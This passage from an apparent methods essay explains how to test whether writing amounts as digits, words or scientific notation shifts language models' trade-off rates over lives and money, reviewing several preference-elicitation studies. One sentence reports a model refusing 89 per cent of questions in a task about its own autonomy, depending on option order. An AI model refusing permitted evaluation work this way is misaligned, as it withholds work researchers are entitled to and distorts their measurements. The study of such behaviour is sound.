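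The numerical distance is d = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|), which is the same as 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. (The researchers add a tiny constant to each number so that the formula also works for zero.) The string distance, known as the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. The two can point in opposite directions:

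| Compared with 785 | Numerical distance | String distance |
|---|---|---|
| 685 | 0.127 | 1 |
| 791 | 0.008 | 2 |

On average, numerical distance alone explained about 61 per cent of the variation in the models' ratings, string distance alone about 21 per cent, and both together about 73 per cent, so the models used a mix of the two. Labelling the numbers as integers in programming notation, as in int(785), reduced the share that string distance explained to about 16 per cent but did not eliminate it. Labelling them as strings, as in str(785), raised it to 31 per cent.

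Shared tokens can't explain this. In models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, each of these numbers is a single token, so 785 and 685 have no token in common. The models must have learned from their training text how the numbers are spelled.

Marjieh and colleagues then tested whether the mixture could affect a decision. In their scenario, a model needs a compound with a concentration of about 785 parts per million and has to choose the closer of the only two test tubes available, which contain 685 and 791. The right answer is 791, but 685 looks more like 785 because only one digit differs. The researchers used 6,474 sets of three-digit numbers and 9,995 sets of five-digit numbers, and presented the options in both orders.

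| Model | Errors with three digits | Errors with five digits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.86% | 47.03% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.38% | 19.04% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |

GPT-4o had the lowest error rates of the six models and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest. String similarity can therefore lead a small model to a bad choice even in a realistic setting, but it may barely affect a more capable one. The six did not include any models that reason before answering.

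The experiment has a right answer and gives every number in digits, so it measured neither a trade-off nor a notation shift. It is relevant because notation determines which amounts look alike. "4.2 billion" and "4.2 million" differ by one character, as do 4.2 × 10^9 and 4.2 × 10^6, but in plain digits the same amounts differ by three zeros. If a model is partly influenced by these resemblances, it might respond less strongly to a thousandfold change in cost in the mixed form than in digits. Nobody seems to have tested this. A simple version of the test tube question, with all the options in one notation at a time, would show whether a model has the problem.

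### From reading an amount to weighing it

In the first invented example of a notation shift, a model paid for the health programme in 500 of 1,000 runs with digits and in 620 with number words. If the model always reads digits correctly, misreading can explain the whole 12-point difference only if the model misreads the words in at least 12 per cent of runs, because runs in which it reads them correctly can't add to the difference. At a 12 per cent error rate, the chance of making no errors in 100 comprehension checks is 0.88^100, or about 3 in a million. A perfect score on 100 checks would therefore make misreading a very unlikely explanation for the whole shift.

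This calculation assumes that the model reads the amount as reliably in the dilemma as in the check. Mistral Small 4's uneven results with converted units show that this assumption can fail. The assumption is safer if the check reuses the dilemma's own sentences and figures. The researcher can also ask about the amount in the same conversation, right after the model has chosen, so that the question can't affect the choice. Even then, the model may process the amount differently when asked about it directly than when making the choice.

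Even if a model reads an amount correctly in every notation, its choices may still shift for other reasons, such as the imprecision a notation implies or its resemblance to technical reports. A model could correctly restate "four billion two hundred million dollars" as 4,200,000,000, rank it against other sums and divide it by 1,000, yet still agree to pay it more often than the same sum in digits. None of the studies of reading described here tested how models weigh one good against another, so they can't show how often these other causes change a choice.

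## Estimating the trade-off rate in each notation

To measure how much a notation changes the price a model puts on a life, a researcher offers the model the same lives at several prices and repeats the offers in each notation. The researcher then fits a separate curve to the model's choices for each notation and compares the curves.

### From a ladder of costs to a rate

For the health dilemma, the procedure has four steps:

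1. Keep the number of lives at 1,000 and pick a ladder of costs, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion dollars.
2. Pose the dilemma many times at each cost in each notation, with funding as option A in half the runs and option B in the other half.
3. For each notation, fit a smooth curve to the share of runs in which the model funds the programme.
4. Find the cost at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and divide it by 1,000 to get dollars per life.

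Doubling the cost at each step covers a wide range with few prompts. Fitting a curve to the results is better than picking the tested cost with a funding rate nearest 50 per cent, because the fit uses runs at every cost to estimate the 50 per cent point and also gives a margin of error. For a logistic curve, the usual S-shaped choice, the most informative costs are those at which the model funds the programme in about 18 and 82 per cent of runs. The test still needs some costs in between, since two points aren't enough to check the curve's shape.

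Option order matters most near the crossing. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and 3,000 dollars, and it answered A in both orders. At 10,000 dollars it always took the money, and at 1,000 dollars it always took the car. They conclude that GPT-4o expresses indifference by answering A, and they found that averaging the two orders made their fitted utilities predict other choices much better. But averaging doesn't narrow down GPT-4o's price for the car, which could lie almost anywhere between 1,000 and 10,000 dollars. A researcher should therefore also fit each order separately and report the gap between the two crossings.

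In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios. They removed the order bias by taking half the difference between the log odds of choosing A before and after the options swapped places. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A choices to B choices. Suppose the log odds of A are 2.0 when A means funding the programme and −1.0 after the swap. The preference for funding is then (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5, and the remaining 0.5 is the preference for the letter A.

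### Exchange rates from utilities

Mazeika and colleagues calculated their exchange rates between lives without a separate ladder for every pair of goods. They first gave each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model's choices favour it. In their statistical model, each utility varies from one choice to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that the model prefers outcome x to outcome y is

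P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal means give 50 per cent. If the difference in means equals the square root in the formula, the probability is 84 per cent. The researchers asked most questions ten times. To save queries, they chose new pairs as they went, favouring outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

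For each good, they then fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

to the utilities of different amounts N. The number a sets how fast utility grows with the amount, and b sets its starting level. Every doubling adds the same utility, so going from 10 lives to 20 counts for as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

Two amounts of different goods are worth the same when their utilities are equal. If lives have the values a₁ and b₁, and money has a₂ and b₂, the sum M that equals N lives follows from

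a₁ ln N + b₁ = a₂ ln M + b₂

M = exp((a₁ ln N + b₁ − b₂) / a₂).

With the invented values a₁ = 0.4, b₁ = 0, a₂ = 0.5 and b₂ = −8.316, 1,000 lives are worth 4.2 billion dollars, or 4.2 million each. Ten lives are worth about 105 million dollars, or 10.5 million each. The rate is the same at every scale only if a₁ and a₂ are equal.

The method assumes that utility really does follow the logarithm of the amount. Mazeika and colleagues report that it often does, very closely, and they dropped any good whose average squared error exceeded 0.05. The method also assumes that an outcome keeps the same utility whatever stands next to it. That is more doubtful. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other two, the strength of preference between the original two changed in all twelve models. On a scale where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.12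 and 0.92. (Other researchers have disputed some of the published exchange rates on further grounds.)

With this method, a researcher can enter "1,000 lives" and "one thousand lives" as separate outcomes and fit a curve for each notation. If only b differs between the curves, switching notation changes the utility by the same amount for every number of lives. If a differs, the effect depends on the number of lives.

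### A choice model with a term for notation

The same idea works directly on the choices from a ladder of costs:

P(choose lives) = logistic(k + a ln N − c ln M + d·w)

Here N is the number of lives, M is the money, and w is 1 when the lives figure is in words and 0 when it is in digits. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number x into a probability and gives 50 per cent when x is 0. The values a and c measure how strongly the model responds to lives and to cost, k is a constant, and d is the effect of the notation. If the researcher changes the notation of the money figure instead, as in the cautious first test, w describes that figure's notation and the algebra is the same.

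At the indifference point M*, the probability is 50 per cent, so the expression in brackets must be zero:

k + a ln N − c ln M* + d·w = 0

ln M* = (k + a ln N + d·w) / c

M* = exp((k + a ln N + d·w) / c)

Writing the number of lives in words instead of digits changes w from 0 to 1 and multiplies M* by exp(d/c). The number itself stays the same, so the rate in dollars per life is multiplied by the same factor. If every prompt uses 1,000 lives, the data can't separate k from a ln N, but the indifference point depends only on their sum.

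Buchanan and Foster give a good reason to use this kind of formula for language models. A model that must answer with one token computes a score for every possible token, then converts the scores into probabilities using a rule mathematically identical to the logit model economists have used for human choices since the 1970s. So the logistic function is exact for an immediate one-letter answer, and the approximation lies in assuming that the gap between the two answers' scores changes linearly with ln N and ln M. The match is less exact for a model that reasons before it answers, because its final scores depend on the reasoning it happened to produce.

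The straight line in ln M can fit the data poorly. In the first invented example, the model funded the programme in 800, 500 and 200 of 1,000 runs at 2, 4.2 and 6 billion dollars. The best-fitting curve crosses 50 per cent at about 3.8 billion dollars and predicts a share of 43 per cent at 4.2 billion, where the model funded the programme half the time. Replacing ln M with M in plain dollars fits better and moves the crossing to about 4.1 billion. Because the choice of curve changes the estimated trade-off rate by almost 10 per cent, the researcher should use the same form for every notation and compare its predictions with the raw shares.

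### How a rate can double while most choices stay the same

Suppose c is 0.5, d is 0.35 and the indifference point with digits is 4.2 billion dollars. Writing the lives in words multiplies the indifference point by exp(0.35 / 0.5) = exp(0.7) = 2.01, which raises the implied value of a life from 4.2 million dollars to about 8.5 million. But at the original cost of 4.2 billion dollars, the probability that the model funds the programme rises only from 50 per cent to logistic(0.35), or 58.7 per cent.

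The change in the share at that point depends only on d, but the change in the rate depends on d divided by c. The next table keeps d at 0.35.

| Response to cost (c) | Share funding at the old indifference point | Rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.7% | 2.01 |
| 1 | 58.7% | 1.42 |
| 2 | 58.7% | 1.19 |
| 5 | 58.7% | 1.07 |

A model with c = 0.5 hardly responds to cost. The cost would have to rise 256-fold to lower its share from 80 to 20 per cent, so offsetting even a small notation effect takes a large change in cost. In the first invented example of a notation shift, the share rose by 12 points but the rate by only 19 per cent, which implies a much steeper curve, with c at about 2.8.

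Real models differ greatly in steepness. Buchanan and Foster estimated that a one-unit improvement in a portfolio's utility changes the score by 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, and by 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B. Their estimates of risk aversion, which are ratios like the trade-off rate, differed by less than a factor of four across all the models. A model whose share moves by 2 points may therefore have had a larger change in its trade-off rate than one whose share moves by 9.

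Sampling settings also affect the two measures differently. Temperature divides all the scores by the same number before the model picks a token, so halving it doubles both c and d. In the worked example, the share at the old indifference point would rise to 66.8 per cent, but the trade-off rate would still double. This holds when the model answers immediately with one letter.

### How many choices, and how many dilemmas

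To detect a change from p₁ to p₂ in the share, a researcher needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent choices in each notation. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5 per cent test, which raises a false alarm in one study in twenty when there is no shift. The 0.84 comes from 80 per cent power, meaning that four studies in five would detect a shift of this size. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.5866, n is about 515.

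Smaller shifts take far more choices to detect. If writing numbers as words raised the rate by 19 per cent instead of doubling it, a model with c = 0.5 would require about 8,300 choices per notation. A model with c = 2.8 would require only about 270, because its curve is steeper and the same change in the rate changes the share more.

A study can detect a shift and still measure its size imprecisely. With 515 choices per notation, the 95 per cent interval for the factor of 2.01 runs from about 1.2 to 3.3, even if the researcher knows c exactly. Estimating c adds more uncertainty. Buchanan and Foster calculate the error of such ratios with the delta method, which combines the errors of the two coefficients, but they caution that it is less suitable when the ratio is weakly determined. Here, d/c is weakly determined when c is close to zero, because a small error in c then changes the ratio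 a lot.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A researcher could get 515 choices in each notation by running one prompt 515 times. That would show fairly precisely how notation affects that prompt, but not how it affects a dilemma about flood defences or road safety, because every run repeats the same wording, numbers and quirks.

Posing every dilemma in both notations helps, because a general fondness for flood defences cancels out. Differences in the notation effect itself don't cancel. Suppose d averages 0.35 but varies between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 0.5. With r runs of each dilemma in each notation, and shares near 50 per cent, the number of dilemmas needed is about

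(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5² + 8/r) / 0.35².

| Runs per notation | Dilemmas needed | Choices in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 530 | 1,060 |
| 10 | 67 | 1,340 |
| 50 | 26 | 2,600 |
| 500 | 17 | 17,000 |

The estimate needs at least 16 dilemmas, however many times each is run. Running 67 dilemmas 10 times each meets the same requirement as running 17 dilemmas 500 times each, with less than a tenth of the queries. Writing 67 good dilemmas takes longer, so about 26 dilemmas with 50 runs each may be the practical choice. The margins of error should come from resampling whole dilemmas, not single runs.

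*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* used 240 different choices between hotel rooms and assumed that the errors were independent, while noting that order bias would break this assumption. Even with that many choices, swapping the two rooms in every question raised GPT-4o's price for a harbour view from 116 to 365 Hong Kong dollars, though it changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's only from 264 to 241. If a model's prices triple when the options are swapped, a doubled rate under a new notation would be weak evidence that the notation had an effect.

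### A moved curve, a flatter curve or a misread amount

The factor exp(d/c) describes the notation shift fully only if the whole curve moves and keeps its slope. The researcher can test this by adding a term that lets the slope change:

P(choose lives) = logistic(k + a ln N − c ln M + d·w + e·w·ln(M / 4.2 billion))

If e is zero, the curves are parallel. To test whether it is, the researcher fits the formula with and without the extra term and doubles the gain in log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit. If the choices are independent, a result above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. If the slope changes, the effect of notation varies with cost, and the researcher has to report both curves instead of a single factor.

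The invented shares below show why several costs are needed. With digits, the model has c = 3 and an indifference point of 4.2 billion dollars. Each of the other rows shows one way a second notation could change its choices.

| Share funding at a cost of | 1.05 billion | 4.2 billion | 16.8 billion | 67.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.5% | 50.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Rate doubles, same slope | 99.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
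| Flatter curve (c = 1), same indifference point | 80.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Cost always read as a tenth | 100.0% | 99.9% | 94.0% | 19.6% |
| Cost read as a tenth in one run in five | 98.8% | 60.0% | 20.0% | 3.9% |

With the flatter curve, the indifference point is the same, but the model responds less to cost, as it might if an awkward notation led it to guess more often. A researcher who tested only 16.8 billion dollars would therefore report that the notation makes the model more generous, and one who tested only 1.05 billion would report the opposite.

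A model that always reads the cost as a tenth of its true size produces a parallel curve, with the indifference point at exactly ten times its old value. In the formula, d/c is then ln 10, or about 2.3. If the estimated factor is close to 10, 100 or 1,000, the researcher should therefore return to the comprehension checks first.

Occasional misreading is harder to recognise. It raises the share at high costs, much as a flatter curve does, but leaves the share at low costs almost unchanged. The crossing moves to about 5 billion dollars, so the rate rises by 19 per cent, the same as in the first invented example of a notation shift. Because the rate does not change by a factor of ten, the only sign of the error is the lopsided curve, and most of that lopsidedness would not show on a ladder that stopped at 6 billion dollars.

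### When the data give no usable rate

If a model funds the programme at every cost on the ladder, the highest cost is only a lower bound on its indifference point. Buchanan and Foster check for this by testing whether the log odds are positive at some of the tested amounts and negative at others. If this is true for digits but not for words, the researcher can extend the ladder or report a bound, but can't calculate a factor.

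Software often prints a rate anyway, by extending the fitted curve past the data. In the hotel study, the two rooms never differed in price by more than 1,600 Hong Kong dollars. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying, the fitted model put Gemini 3.1 Pro's price for access to the hotel club at 92,562 dollars, 58 times that maximum. The high figure does reflect how little price influenced Gemini's choices, but its exact size comes from extending the curve.

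Adding three examples in which the traveller chose the more expensive room made the price coefficient positive, as if Gemini preferred to pay more, and the researchers declined to interpret the resulting prices. In the notation model, c would be negative and exp(d/c) would have no sensible meaning. The choice curve can also reverse direction. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Qwen3-8B showed the largest raw shift in one set of experiments, but the researchers discarded it because the model's choices didn't change steadily in one direction as the sure payment rose.

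Many recent models have the opposite problem and switch from one option to the other within a single rung. GPT-5.6 Sol did this when choosing between a gamble and sure payments that rose in steps of one unit of play money. Its estimated indifference point was 9.50 units, with an interval from 9.02 to 9.98, nearly the whole gap between two rungs. If a notation had moved the true point from 9.1 to 9.9, the shift would not have shown up in the data, even with more runs. The steepness c is also impossible to estimate, because any very steep curve fits.

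A finer ladder does help. The researcher can repeatedly test the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of the interval that contains the switch. Five such tests narrow a range of 2 to 8 billion dollars to an interval about 4 per cent wide. Costs such as 4.137 billion dollars are clumsy in number words, so it makes sense to stop at one decimal place, which still gives steps of about 2 per cent near 4.2 billion.

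With an open model, researchers can read the scores for A and B directly. The gap between the scores shows how far the model is from indifference, even if it would choose A 9,999 times in 10,000. Buchanan and Foster needed to run each prompt only once, since the scores don't vary from run to run. For the closed models, they mostly had to estimate the probabilities from repeated choices.

Refusals can distort a trade-off rate without any obvious sign. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* left Claude Opus 5.5 out of its main analysis because the model refused so many questions. In a task about its own autonomy, the model refused 89 per cent of calls when the gamble came first and 1 per cent when the sure option did. Since the order of the options changed the refusal rate that much, a change of notation might change it too. Suppose a model refuses 300 of 1,000 runs in one notation and funds the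 programme in 350 of the other 700. It funds the programme in 50 per cent of its answers, but that figure could have been anything from 35 to 65 per cent if it had answered every time. If refusal rates differ between notations, the researcher should calculate the trade-off rate twice for each notation, first counting every refusal as a decision to fund the programme and then counting every refusal as a decision not to.

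The last problem is that making many comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. Testing four notations against digits in five models gives 20 comparisons. If no notation had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 per cent level would be 64 per cent. Holm's correction limits this risk by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be at most 0.05 / 20, the next at most 0.05 / 19, and so on until one fails. When *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* applied the correction to 42 usable comparisons of play money with and without a stated consequence, 20 remained significant.

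At the stricter threshold of 0.05 / 20, a study needs about 980 independent choices per notation, instead of 515, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift from 50 to 58.7 per cent. A researcher who can't collect that many can name one comparison in advance as the main test, such as digits against number words in a single model, and treat the others as exploratory.

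## What experiments on model choices have found so far

No published experiment seems to have changed only the notation of an amount and then measured a model's choices over lives, money or harms, though such a test may appear in the appendix of a paper on another topic. Researchers have varied digits, number words and scientific notation in tests of arithmetic and number comparison. For now, the evidence on choices comes from experiments that changed something close to notation, such as the wording of a probability or the currency of a price.

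### Even odds in different words

The closest test is the play-money experiment in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, a study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The model chooses between a sure amount and a gamble that pays 20 units or nothing, with a 50 per cent chance of each. (The prompt calls the units "Tokens", but they are unrelated to the tokens a model reads.) The sure amount runs from 5 to 15 units in steps of one, and each amount is tested 50 times, for a total of 550 choices per version of the prompt.

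A model that considers only average payoff will choose a gamble averaging 10 units when the sure amount is 9, and the sure amount when it is 11. If it also chooses a sure 10, where the two options tie, its fitted indifference point is about 9.5.

The researchers wrote 37 versions of the prompt meant to carry the same information, each changing one feature. Most changed the tone or layout, and four reworded the odds.

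| Version | The gamble | The sure option |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% chance of 20, 50% chance of 0 | exactly 10 |
| One probability | 50% chance of 20, otherwise 0 | exactly 10 |
| Decimals | 0.50 probability of 20, 0.50 probability of 0 | exactly 10 |
| Frequencies | 20 in 5 of 10 times, 0 in 5 of 10 times | exactly 10 |
| Sure option as a gamble | 50% chance of 20, 50% chance of 0 | 100% chance of 10 |

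Only the decimal and frequency versions changed the notation of a probability. The payoffs stayed in digits in every version.

The next table shows how far each kind of change moved the indifference point, in units of play money. The first two rows exclude the fifth of the versions that deviated most.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
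| Rewriting it | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding one sentence | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Swapping the options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Showing all the sure amounts at once | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changing the reply format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

The zeros in the first row are weaker evidence than they look. Trimming a fifth of the 37 versions removes about seven, and only four versions reworded the odds, so all four could have been removed. The steps of one unit can also hide small effects, as noted earlier. Finally, 50 per cent is about the easiest probability to rewrite, so a model could treat "50%" and "5 in 10" alike but still treat 0.0003 and "3 in 10,000" differently.

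The spread of 0.860 shows that rewording in general affected Opus 5, but not that decimals or frequencies did, because the table pools them with legalese and sports commentary. With 50 runs at each step, the standard error of the model's indifference point is only about 0.04 units (0.312 divided by the square root of 50), so chance can't explain a spread that large.

Opus 5 is the least stable model on both of the paper's stability measures, although the text describes it as "substantially more stable than the other models". The researchers define both measures as spreads, so a larger number means a less stable model, and Opus 5 has the largest number in every row.

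In another experiment in the same study, Opus 5's indifference point fell by 1.10 units when it chose on behalf of a person instead of itself. A careful adviser might well take into account who bears the risk. Showing the sure amounts together instead of one at a time should make no difference, but it moved the indifference point by more than 1.10 units.

### Rewards of exactly 10, 100 and 1,000 euros

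A side result in *Cash or Comfort?* comes closer to showing that the form of a sum can change a choice about money. The researchers told six models from 2024 and early 2025 to act as assistants managing a user's appointments. In one scenario, the user has just arrived for an appointment and can get part of the price back by waiting, and the model must accept or decline the offer in one word. Other scenarios involved walking, hunger and painful electric shocks. The rewards ranged from 0.10 to 1,000 euros, and the researchers put each offer to each model five times.

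Most models switched cleanly from declining low rewards to accepting high ones. But some tended to turn down rewards of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000 euros. The pattern was clearest in DeepSeek V3 when the user had to wait for an appointment, and in Llama 3.3 70B when the user had to wait for food.

Like the earlier test with 1,483, 1,500 and 1,517 deaths, these refusals suggest that the form of the number affects the model's choice. The size of the reward can't explain them, because a model that accepts slightly less than 10 euros for an hour's wait should also accept 10. Chance is also unlikely to explain them, despite the small number of runs, because the refusals formed visible lines across many different waiting times.

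It's less clear which aspect of the form mattered. The models may have treated a perfectly round reward as suspicious. They often refused money offered for no wait, and when the researchers asked why, the models tended to call the offer suspicious. The template's wording is another possible explanation. It stated every reward in euros and cents, so 10 euros would have appeared as the odd phrase "10 euros and 0 cents". The other rewards rose on a logarithmic scale, so most would have included some cents. Repeating the test with plain "10 euros" would help separate the two explanations.

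Letting the models reason before answering greatly reduced these refusals in DeepSeek V3 and Mixtral 8x22B, so the problem may be mostly limited to quick answers from older models. It still matters for experiments that use a series of increasing costs, because 1 billion and 10 billion dollars are natural amounts to choose and might produce different results from 1.1 billion and 9.7 billion.

While debugging, the researchers also found that a much smaller change, a single space in the prompt, could switch Gemini 2.0 Flash from accepting an offer to rejecting it, even with random sampling turned off. Because a space changes the tokens but not the meaning, this is about as close as the published evidence on choices gets to an effect of tokens alone. However, it is one case found by accident, so it shows that such flips can happen but not how often they do.

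### A different currency

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* converted its hotel prices from Hong Kong dollars to US dollars at a rate of 0.13, which changed the numerals as well as the currency.

| Currency | Lowest price | | | | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong dollars | 1,600 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| US dollars | 208 | 260 | 312 | 364 | 416 |

The researchers converted the resulting valuations back into Hong Kong dollars and found them broadly similar to the originals. This rules out, at least for most of the rooms' features, the possibility that the models ignored the currency and responded only to the size of the numerals. If they had, Gemini 3.1 Pro's valuation of a harbour view, which averaged 252 Hong Kong dollars over both option orders, would have become 252 US dollars, or about 1,940 Hong Kong dollars. Every feature would have appeared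 to be worth nearly eight times as much, and the researchers did not find such an increase across the board.

There were exceptions. GPT-4o's choices placed a higher value on club access when prices were in US dollars, overtaking Llama 3.3 70B, which had valued it most in the original currency. In one run, Llama's choices favored lower floors over higher ones. But the value it placed on an extra floor already varied with the order of the rooms, from 8 Hong Kong dollars in one order to 28 in the other.

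The conversion also made the prices shorter and less round, and it may have changed where the hotel seemed to be. A room price of 208 US dollars is more likely to prompt a comparison with American hotels than one of 1,600 Hong Kong dollars. The effects of these changes could have partly cancelled out, so the result is reassuring about currency conversion as a whole but doesn't rule out an effect from any single change.

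### A different language

Changing the language had much larger effects. The table shows the reward, in euros, at which each model in *Cash or Comfort?* accepted an hour's wait half the time.

| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 6.14 | 1.72 | over 1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 3.95 | 2.59 | 4.26 |
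| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 7.40 | 10.88 | 4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 90.32 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 16.34 | 29.99 | 5.94 |

The researchers report increases of up to two orders of magnitude. Llama's change in Chinese was even larger, from accepting about one euro to refusing a thousand. Yet Llama hardly reacted to anything else. Its price stayed between 0.92 and 0.96 euros when the researchers changed the type of appointment, mentioned the user's gender or put the request in the first person. A model that passes a set of paraphrase tests could therefore still fail a test of notation.

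The language experiment provides almost no evidence about notation. Translation changed the instructions, the description of the user and the words for accepting and declining, but presumably not the digits in the offer. The models may have been more cautious in some languages because of what they had learned from text in those languages, or they may just have been worse at following the prompt. Neither explanation has much to do with how a model reads an amount.

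### The dispute over exchange rates between lives

The best-known argument about wording concerns the exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues calculated for GPT-4o. In their prompt, one option might be that 600 Christians are saved from a terminal illness, and the other that 500 Muslims are. Neither option specified what happened to the other group.

A reader of the paper reran the experiment with the released code, then changed the template so that one option said the 600 Christians are saved and the 500 Muslims die, and the other said the reverse. The differences between groups shrank considerably.

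| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original template | Reworded template |
|---|---|---|
| US lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The order of the groups stayed the same, but the largest gaps fell by a factor of about four. (Even with the original template, the reader got 6.2 American lives per Japanese life, where the paper had roughly ten.)

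The reader argued that the original template lets a model pick the more welcome piece of news. Hearing that somebody in Nigeria has survived malaria is good news, but hearing the same about somebody in the United States also suggests that malaria may be spreading there. A model could therefore prefer the first message without valuing American lives any less.

Mazeika replied that the team had meant to ask about states of the world compared with a baseline. He said a prompt that spells out who dies describes different states of the world, so different results are to be expected. He added that the utilities had barely changed when the team specified that the people saved "would otherwise die", and that terminal illness exists everywhere, so news of it reveals little about a country. He agreed that the model has no single utility function. He said that letting it reason first brings the exchange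 rates much closer to one.

The reader was not persuaded, and pointed out that Mazeika had called the options not mutually exclusive in one reply and clearly exclusive in the next. The two never settled the matter. Mazeika is right that the templates aren't strictly equivalent, because one states deaths that the other leaves unstated. But this also supports the reader's practical point that a figure of six or ten American lives per Japanese life means little without the exact question that produced it.

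These results show how large an ordinary wording effect can be, but they aren't evidence about notation, since every version gave the numbers in digits. If switching from digits to number words doubled a model's price for a life, the effect would still be smaller than the one this change of template produced. Mazeika's defence wouldn't apply to a notation effect, though, because digits and number words for the same amount describe the same state of the world.

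The reader had seen GPT-4o-mini choose 30 dollars for itself over saving a person's life 68 per cent of the time, but when Mazeika tried, it chose to save the person every time. When the reader tried again, identical requests sometimes favoured the money by about 60 to 40 and sometimes the person by about 90 to 10, and each pattern lasted for several requests in a row. Mazeika hadn't seen this in his own experiments. If it happened during a notation study that tested all the digits first and all the words afterwards, the researcher could record a shift of 50 percentage points that had nothing to do with the notation.

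In the hotel study, adding a couple of sentences about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets nearly doubled the price of a harbour view for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled it for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Cutting the description of the club to a bare mention of access roughly halved its price in all three models. The sunsets are new information, so some increase is reasonable. But if part of the effect comes from length alone, writing a cost in long number words could also make models give it more weight.

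### Does calculating make a model immune?

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* contains the best argument for expecting little or no notation shift in recent models. It suggests that newer models give steadier answers because they increasingly calculate the average payoff of each option and pick the higher one. The result of that calculation doesn't depend on how the question is phrased, so a model that reads "twenty" and "20" as the same amount will calculate an average payoff of ten for a 50% chance of either.

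The indifference point of OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.57 units for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which is where a model that decides by the average should be. The models' answers also became less sensitive to order and format over the same period. Older models came closer to the average when they could reason first or see all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier.

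Newer models differ from older ones in how they use the average payoff, not in their ability to calculate it. The researchers had two other language models analyse 13,538 replies in which a model had gone against the average payoff. With three exceptions, every model had stated an average in at least 93 per cent of such replies, and the average was rarely wrong. Older models mostly calculated the average but then gave the story more weight. Newer models more often relied on the average alone. Among the replies that followed the average, the share that ignored the story rose from 35 per cent for GPT-4o to 93 per cent for GPT-5.6. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence comes from the models' stated reasons, which may not be their real ones.

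So a model is protected if it calculates and then acts on the result, but even the steadiest models don't always do that. GPT-5.6 Sol was not affected by rewording in the gamble for play money. In a separate experiment with dollars, it was risk-neutral when the gamble was worth 10 dollars on average, but accepted about 8 per cent less than the average when the gamble was worth 10 million. At that level, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted about 15 per cent less, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 24 per cent less. Something about the larger sums made the models cautious, but it wasn't difficulty with arithmetic, because the prompt stated the average payoff.

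Results were similar in realistic scenarios. In most of the 13 that researchers tested, including one about how long patients would live after treatment, most models chose the option with the better average outcome. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly cautious when investing teachers' pensions, and Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six scenarios. In one reply about the pensions, Opus 5 wrote that the riskier fund had the higher average return, but chose the safer one because a shortfall would hurt people who could not make up the loss. When a model weighs considerations like these, a downside that looks vaguer or more technical could plausibly count for a little more or less.

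The researchers also found that cautious choices held up better under rewording when the bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. In these scenarios, rewording moved the indifference point by only 1 to 6 per cent of the distance between the gamble's two outcomes. The indifference point moved by 15 to 24 per cent when the bad outcome was just a lower number, such as less revenue or fewer trips. In both groups, the models' indifference points were far from the average payoff. The researchers tentatively suggest that a model is stable when the scenario leaves it with one obvious rule to follow, such as maximising the average or never letting the bridge close. Without such a rule, they suggest, it has to decide what matters each time, and small changes in the prompt can change its choice.

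That explanation rests on only three specially written scenarios of each kind, but if it's right, the health dilemma seems vulnerable to changes in notation. Every scenario in the study compares amounts of the same thing, such as years or tonnes of grain, so a calculation can settle it. In the health dilemma, a model can calculate the cost of 4.2 million dollars per life, but it can't determine from that calculation whether the cost is too high.

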